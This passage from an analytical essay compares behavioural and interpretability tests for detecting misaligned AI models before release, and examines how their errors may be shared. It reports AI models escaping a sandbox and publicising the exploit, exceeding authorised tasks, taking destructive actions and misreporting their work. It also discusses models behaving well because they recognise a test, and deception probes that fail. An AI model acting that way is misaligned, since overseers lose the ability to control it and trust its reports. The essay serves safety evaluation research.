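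With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which was also behavioral, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text outside the chat format. Interpretability tools did less well. They helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. For those models, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, reduced success across all models to 22.3%.

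These results are weak evidence about how the AND rule would perform. The investigator still had chat access when it used an interpretability tool, so the audits did not show what it could have found from internal evidence alone. Every model had something to find, and the investigator always had to make ten guesses, so the audits could not produce a false positive rate. To use such an audit as one of the two tests that must agree, a company would first have to audit normal models too and decide which findings count as positive.

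### What developers do with both kinds of evidence

Developers already compare internal and behavioral findings in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes what Anthropic found in early versions of that model. One version escaped a restricted test environment and then posted about the exploit on public websites. Another time, the model shut down more evaluation jobs than the user had requested. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic also found internal features (patterns of activation that researchers associate with a concept) related to concealment and strategic manipulation.

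Both kinds of evidence were also positive, in a loose sense, for the later Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. Anthropic still released the model. Requiring both kinds of evidence to agree before blocking a release would have stopped this one if the thresholds were low, but probably not if the requirement demanded evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

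The two kinds of evidence can also appear to conflict because "behavior" includes both a model's written reasoning and its actions. *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment regularly accompanied forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no hint of them. A company that read only the reasoning would have recorded a negative behavioral result and a positive internal one, but checking the actions as well would have made both results positive.

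Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses interpretability in a way that is closer to the OR rule. The model had the best results of any Anthropic model on an automated behavioral audit. Anthropic put its analysis of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment was, so a worrying internal finding would then count against a clean behavioral record.

Behavioral evidence can also change a company's assessment without confirmation from interpretability. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving the behavior of Anthropic's models in cybersecurity evaluations.

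### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, since nobody has measured the real rates. Suppose 5% of the models developers test are misaligned. The behavioral test detects 80% of them and the interpretability test detects 70%, and each wrongly flags 5% of aligned models.

If the errors are independent, the AND rule has a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and a false positive rate of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose instead that the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among misaligned models and also among aligned ones. The covariances are then:

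- Misaligned models: 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.073
- Aligned models: 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.019

Adding these raises the AND rule's sensitivity to 63% and its false positive rate to 2.15%, nearly nine times the rate under independence. Among 1,000 models, 50 of them misaligned, the policies give these results:

| Policy | Misaligned models paused | Aligned models paused | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
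| Behavioral test alone | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| Interpretability test alone | 35 | 48 | 42% |
| AND rule, independent errors | 28 | 2 | 92% |
| AND rule, correlation of 0.4 | 32 | 20 | 61% |
| OR rule, independent errors | 47 | 93 | 34% |
| OR rule, correlation of 0.4 | 43 | 75 | 37% |

A company that paused after two positives would almost always be right if the errors were independent, but with the correlation it would be wrong about two times in five. If only 1% of models were misaligned, the PPV would be 69% with independent errors and 23% with the correlation.

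The AND rule also leaves many misaligned models in use. If the tests' errors are independent, it misses 22 of the 50, compared with 10 for the behavioral test alone. Twelve of those 22 tested positive on behavior and negative on interpretability. About 45 aligned models had the same results, so a model with these results has a 21% chance of being misaligned, four times the rate before testing. The AND rule would not require the company to pause it.

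### Needless pauses and missed models

The main argument for requiring agreement is that false alarms could destroy the commitment. A pause may cost a company revenue and let competitors get ahead. If most pauses proved needless, as they would with either test alone in the example, managers would have good reason to weaken or drop the policy. They might also accept a strong commitment, such as stopping all work on a model, only if weak evidence could not trigger it.

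Developers also run many behavioral tests on each model. If a company ran 20 independent tests with a 5% false positive rate each, and paused after any positive, it would pause 64% of aligned models. Requiring interpretability evidence to agree would reduce these false alarms, but the company could also raise the thresholds of the behavioral tests or require several of them to be positive. Interpretability has an advantage over those options only if it adds information that the behavioral tests don't provide.

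Requiring both kinds of evidence to agree might reduce false positives, since each has its own innocent explanations. A model may give a false report because it misread an error message. A deception probe may give a high score because of a conversation's subject. A misread error message wouldn't explain a high probe score, so two positives are harder to dismiss, unless the same feature of the test scenario caused both.

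How much this is worth depends on the harm of missing a misaligned model relative to the harm of a needless pause. In the invented example, leaving out the extremes at which never pausing or always pausing would be best, each policy causes the least total harm in these ranges:

| Policy | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule | below 3.8 | below 3.2 |
| Behavioral test alone | 3.8 to 6.4 | 3.2 to 8.1 |
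| OR rule | above 6.4 | above 8.1 |

Requiring both kinds of evidence to agree is therefore best only if missing a misaligned model is less than about four times as bad as pausing needlessly. That could be true if the misalignment is mild, such as a tendency to flatter users, and the pause lasts a year, but it is hard to believe if the misalignment is severe and the pause lasts two weeks.

Needless pauses would also be infrequent for a company that tests few models. If it tested ten models a year, the behavioral test alone would cause a needless pause about every two years, and the OR rule would cause about one a year. The AND rule would nearly eliminate needless pauses if errors were independent, but it would miss a misaligned model every four or five years, while the behavioral test alone would miss one every ten years.

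Another objection is that current interpretability methods are weak. If an interpretability test detected only 19% of misaligned models, the figure for deceptive runs at the probe's strictest threshold, requiring agreement would miss at least 81% of them, however good the behavioral test was. It would also miss a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test, even if the interpretability test flagged it, and interpretability is most needed to expose such models.

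A company that wants to release a model benefits when the second test finds nothing, and it may also design the test, set the threshold and decide how hard to look. Medicine has no close parallel to these incentives. Outside evaluators do not always check for misalignment. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it examined the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. A company could also avoid the commitment by doing no interpretability work, unless the policy counted a missing result as positive.

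Waiting for confirmation can be dangerous too. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Requiring an interpretability study first would have made little sense, because the model had already broken the restriction and stopping the run had little downside.

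These arguments support different standards of evidence for different actions. In HIV testing, for example, one reactive result is enough to discard donated blood but not to diagnose the donor. A developer could likewise delay a release and investigate after one positive result, but require two before abandoning a model or stopping a line of research. The delay would have to last until the investigation ended. Otherwise, the developer could wait for the delay to expire and release the model anyway.

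### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help, in October 2026, but shelved the release on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Mint adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users about its work.

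All of this evidence is behavioral. The press reports mention no interpretability findings, although OpenAI may have had some it did not disclose. They also give no error rates for the tests, so outsiders cannot estimate the chance that the decision was a false alarm.

Under an agreement requirement, these results alone would not have obliged OpenAI to shelve the model. If an interpretability test had also been positive, OpenAI would have had to shelve the model, as it did. If the test had been negative, or if OpenAI had not run one, the commitment would not have applied. OpenAI could still have shelved the model voluntarily, but the requirement would have made a difference at a company determined to launch.

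Whether a negative interpretability result should have counted in the model's favor depends on the condition being tested for. If the condition is that a model oversteps its permissions and misreports its actions, the behavioral tests had already shown it directly. Asking for interpretability evidence as well would be like ordering a blood test to find out whether a patient with a high thermometer reading has a fever. Checking with a second thermometer might be worthwhile, and OpenAI's equivalent would be to repeat the behavioral tests.

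The same behavior is weaker evidence of a hidden aim. Jain described a trade-off in which OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness", its habit of giving up on difficult tasks. Training a model to persist could also make it carry on without permission, even if it has no hidden aim. Interpretability evidence might help to distinguish these explanations, but the decision not to release the model did not depend on which was correct, because users would receive false reports in either case.

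The answer matters more for what OpenAI does next. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for future versions of GPT-6. More training may fix excessive persistence, but if the model has a hidden aim, it might only teach the model to behave better in tests, and OpenAI would have a stronger reason to start again from an earlier version.

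## Errors that interpretability and behavioral tests could share, and how to measure them

In the invented example, a correlation of 0.4 between the two tests raised the number of needless pauses from 2 to 20 per 1,000 models. That correlation was a guess, because nobody appears to have measured how often interpretability and behavioral tests are wrong about the same model. But researchers have studied several things that could mislead both.

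### Fiction and role-play

A model that plays a character may say false things without trying to deceive anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility for classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure and described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scenario was real and think it treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

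Probes can react to role-play too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three open models, half of them truthful answers from the ordinary assistant and half false answers in the voice of a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three, most of the earlier probes they tried gave the characters' false answers higher dishonesty scores than the truthful answers. A behavioral test that checks answers against the facts would flag the same false answers, so both tests would be positive for a model that was only role-playing as instructed.

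Whether that counts as an error depends on what the tests are meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count these answers as lies, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. For a company looking for hidden aims, these answers would be false alarms on both tests.

Some of the probes did not respond to truth at all. When each answer follows its own prompt, a probe can separate true answers from false ones just by detecting the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character prompt. The table shows how often a probe gave a false answer a higher dishonesty score than a true one; chance would give 50%.

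| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 86% | 44% |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 94% | 82% |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 91% | 90% |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own training set | 98% | 98% |

After the character prompt, the first two probes usually scored the truthful answer as more dishonest. One explanation is that they partly detect disobedience, since a model told to be a flat-earther disobeys by saying the Earth is round. In another test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to score correct answers in the wrong format as more dishonest than incorrect answers in the right format.

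A model that breaks an instruction for a good reason could therefore set off both a probe and a behavioral test for disobedience. Odd habits of style are another possible cause of shared false positives. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives set off deception probes, and the auditors could not cleanly correct for them. How often these causes produce false positives on both tests for the same model is still conjecture. Better training can remove some of the causes, as the last row of the table shows. The training examples for the probe in that row included prompts that ordered the model to answer wrongly, so obedience and truth no longer went together.

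### Labels and analysts

Two HIV kits can share false positives because they contain the same protein. A probe and a behavioral test could share false positives because the probe was trained on the behavioral test's labels. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their probes on the verdicts of an AI judge that had read the transcripts. If the labels contain a consistent mistake, the probe may learn to repeat it and then appear to confirm it. Random mistakes in the labels do little harm, since a probe cannot learn a pattern from them.

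*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a consistent mistake of this kind, though in detecting diligence rather than misalignment. A behavioral detector was supposed to recognize when an AI agent checked its own calculations, but it counted any repeated use of the calculator as a check. This error caused 12 of its 14 disagreements with human reviewers. A probe trained on the detector's labels would probably learn to recognize repetition, and so would agree with the detector even when the detector was wrong.

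Probes can also be trained on labels that depend on the facts in a transcript rather than on a judgment about the model's motives. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, although they relied on another AI model to make that estimate.

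Analysts can also introduce shared errors. If they know that a model behaved suspiciously, they may search its internals until they find something that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It reports that several common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An analyst who searches long enough could therefore find false evidence of misalignment in an aligned model, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

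### Models that recognize a test

Both tests can miss a misaligned model that behaves well only when it recognizes an evaluation. The behavioral test records the good behavior, and if the interpretability test uses the same prompts, it examines activations from that same behavior. The interpretability test may still detect an aim that the model is not acting on, but neither test has a representative sample of what the model does.

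Suppose the sensitivities in the invented example, 80% and 70%, were measured on models that never notice they are being tested, but one in five misaligned models in real use does notice and passes both tests. If the errors are otherwise independent, the AND rule's sensitivity falls from 56% to 45% and the OR rule's from 94% to 75%. No rule for combining these two tests could find more than 80% of the misaligned models.

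Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment in which they edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that the situation was a test. These edits changed how often the models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). Later results are mixed. The same paper also cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who made similar edits to open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

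Developers usually measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested, which can badly understate it. The UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Anyone who looked only at the first row would conclude that the newer model was less aware of being tested. The second row also has a weakness, because the question may put the idea of being tested into the model's context.

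MASK prompts show a similar gap. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least 93.9% of each of six open models' responses to these prompts contained no sign of awareness. Yet when Smith and colleagues asked Google's models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, most of the models found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. (The two studies used different models, so this is only suggestive.)

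If interpretability could detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, a developer would at least know when to distrust a clean result. Donnelly and colleagues tested this by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the activations before it. The table shows the chance that each method scored a response with the symbol higher than one without it, taking the median across four sets of prompts.

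| Method | Best result |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | 66% |
| Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words | 72% |
| Activation oracle, a second model that answers questions about activations | 63% |

These are the best of many variants, chosen after seeing the results, so a developer should expect worse results. Donnelly and colleagues also consider their setting easy in some respects, because the model relied on obvious cues such as the format of exam questions. The symbol is an imperfect label, though, because it did not track the cues about a user's intentions that had made the original model suspicious. Some of the methods' apparent failures may therefore be errors in the label.

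### The search for joint errors

Of the published experiments, *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) comes closest to measuring shared errors directly. They trained 13 versions of two closely related Qwen models to have a hidden belief or behavior, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning and answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82. Two kinds of probe had median balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5.

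The judge had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only the runs in which the hidden belief was visible in the model's reasoning. Their main results also give each detector's accuracy separately, so they don't show how much the detectors' errors overlap. But they have released the models, questions and detectors, so others could rerun the judge and the probes and count the answers that both got wrong.

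Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained much better probes for a similar problem. They used two models that deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, and a behavioral test cannot use the visible denial to tell which model is lying. Their probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This is good evidence that a model's internals can contain information that its answers do not. But it doesn't help measure shared errors, because a behavioral test that gives every denial the same result has zero conditional covariance with the probe by construction.

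Without direct measurements, the best available evidence is about whether different AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

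AI models now do much of the work in behavioral and interpretability tests, such as judging transcripts, labeling training data for probes and interpreting what other tools find. Kim and colleagues also had some models judge others, and found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers. A company that used related models in both kinds of test could build the same mistakes into both.

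Kim and colleagues compared models with one another, not internal evidence with behavior, so their 60% figure doesn't estimate the correlation between interpretability and behavioral tests. Their measure also includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. For tests that can only be positive or negative, the same measure would be 100% even if the tests were independent, because two wrong results about the same case always match.

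In a more closely related experiment, they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with human ratings. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may be an artifact, because a mistaken human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. The possible causes it lists include overly literal reading, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not distinguish between them. Both kinds of judge read the same text, whereas an interpretability test examines the model's internals. The results therefore make it hard to assume that errors in interpretability and behavioral tests have zero correlation,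 but they don't support 0.4 over any other positive value.

### A validation study

Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they take costly steps because of it, such as pausing a deployment. For an agreement requirement, that evidence should include joint errors. A study on the medical pattern could work like this:

1. **Create models of known status in pairs.** Researchers train one model in each pair to have a misaligned aim and give the other the same amount of training in something harmless. Otherwise a test could succeed just by detecting extra training. Some of the harmless models should have habits that might set off both tests, such as writing a lot of fiction.
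2. **Fix the definitions first.** The researchers state what counts as misaligned and what counts as a positive result before anyone runs a test.
3. **Run both tests on every model.** In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, a reviewer chose cases partly because the detectors had flagged them, so the agreement figures do not describe the other cases.
4. **Blind the analysts.** Each team works without the other team's results. The interpretability team also works without the model's answers, and some of the networks it receives should have random weights.
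5. **Vary the prompts.** For half of the models, both tests use the same scenarios, and for the other half they use different ones. If shared errors are common only in the first half, the scenarios are probably causing them.
6. **Publish the full cross-tabulation.** Aligned and misaligned models need separate counts.
7. **Investigate the discordant cases.** The purpose is to learn why one test failed, and the model keeps its original label. Harmless models with two positives need the same attention, since they are the false alarms that the AND rule would let through.

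The study would have to be large. Suppose it includes 30 benign models and none is positive on both tests. If the true rate of double false positives were 9.5%, the study would still have a 5% chance (0.905³⁰) of finding none, so a rate near 10% would remain plausible. In the invented example, that rate would mean about 90 needless pauses per 1,000 models, compared with 28 correct ones.

A correlation of 0.4 would produce a double false positive rate of 2.15%, which would go unnoticed in about half of such studies. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 140 benign models with no double false positives among them. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.25%, the rate under independence, would take about 1,200 such models, more than any feasible study could test.

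These figures assume the models are separate cases. Thirty checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run share almost everything, including any trait that would set off both tests or neither. Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one apparently built from a close relative of the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. The next table shows the extreme case, in which related models always give the same results.

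| Thirty benign models, no double false positive | Separate cases | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 30 | 9.5% |
| Ten families of three | 10 | 26% |
| Thirty checkpoints of one model | 1 | 95% |

The same problem affects existing collections. Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 altered models by installing each of 14 behaviors in the same base model in four ways. These models are useful for comparing auditing tools, but much less informative than 56 models with separate origins would be.

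### Where the medical comparison is weakest

HIV programs can test thousands of unrelated people, while even a large AI developer trains few models from scratch. Researchers could count individual runs instead, which would give them plenty of data on how the tests behave within each model but little on how they would behave on the next one. The agreement requirement applies to whole models. A small study can still expose a very bad pair of tests. If both tests were falsely positive for 10% of benign models, a sample of 30 unrelated benign models would have a 96% chance of including at least one such case.

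The lack of an agreed reference standard is a deeper problem. An RNA test can usually establish whether someone has HIV, but no comparable test shows what a model believes or wants. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have acquired a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead, without any intention of misleading her. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of altered models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

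Researchers can check whether a model holds a belief by looking for its effects on other tasks. Cooney and colleagues asked their models to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. On tasks like this, which the training had not covered, their models acted on the hidden belief about the user's gender 60% of the time in one version and 78% in the other. But this method can confirm only beliefs that visibly affect behavior, so the study would exclude the best-hidden ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining the condition as a behavior, such as "sabotages code when it expects no review", and creating that situation to see whether the model does it. The results would then apply only to that behavior, not to hidden aims in general.

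Even models whose alignment status is known for certain might not resemble the ones that developers worry about. Researchers install a misaligned aim deliberately and quickly, whereas a natural one would develop as a side effect of ordinary training. The method of installation affects detection. Cooney and colleagues tested probes and a third detector, which used the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions. The median balanced accuracy of these detectors was 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 when models had been trained to lie. Sheshadri and colleagues' best auditing tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behavior from documents, but it helped only modestly, if at all, with models that had learned it from example conversations.

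Hollinsworth and colleagues' results partly address this concern. They trained their probes mainly on simple contradictions within a conversation, and the probes still detected lies about hidden goals. Findings about errors in one setting may therefore apply in another, but researchers had also created those hidden goals. A validation study could install misalignment in many ways and check whether the joint error rates stay similar. If the rates vary widely, a developer would have little reason to trust any of them for misalignment that arises naturally. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet test whether detectors work on natural cases, not that the detectors will fail.

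Finally, a model may behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a blood sample does not change. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Some patients' blood pressure rises in the clinic, so doctors have them measure it at home. AI developers can try to make a test seem like ordinary use, but the results vary. When Donnelly and colleagues told their model that it was not being evaluated, its use of the § symbol on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 99.7% to 0.1%. Telling it that it was deployed reduced the rate only to 98.3%, and altering its activations reduced it to 90.6%.

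The model may have accepted the first statement as true, and a more suspicious model might not. The equivalent of measuring at home is to run both tests on a sample of the model's real work. That would show how often the tests disagree in normal conditions, but the testers would not know the model's true status, and any harm it did would be real.
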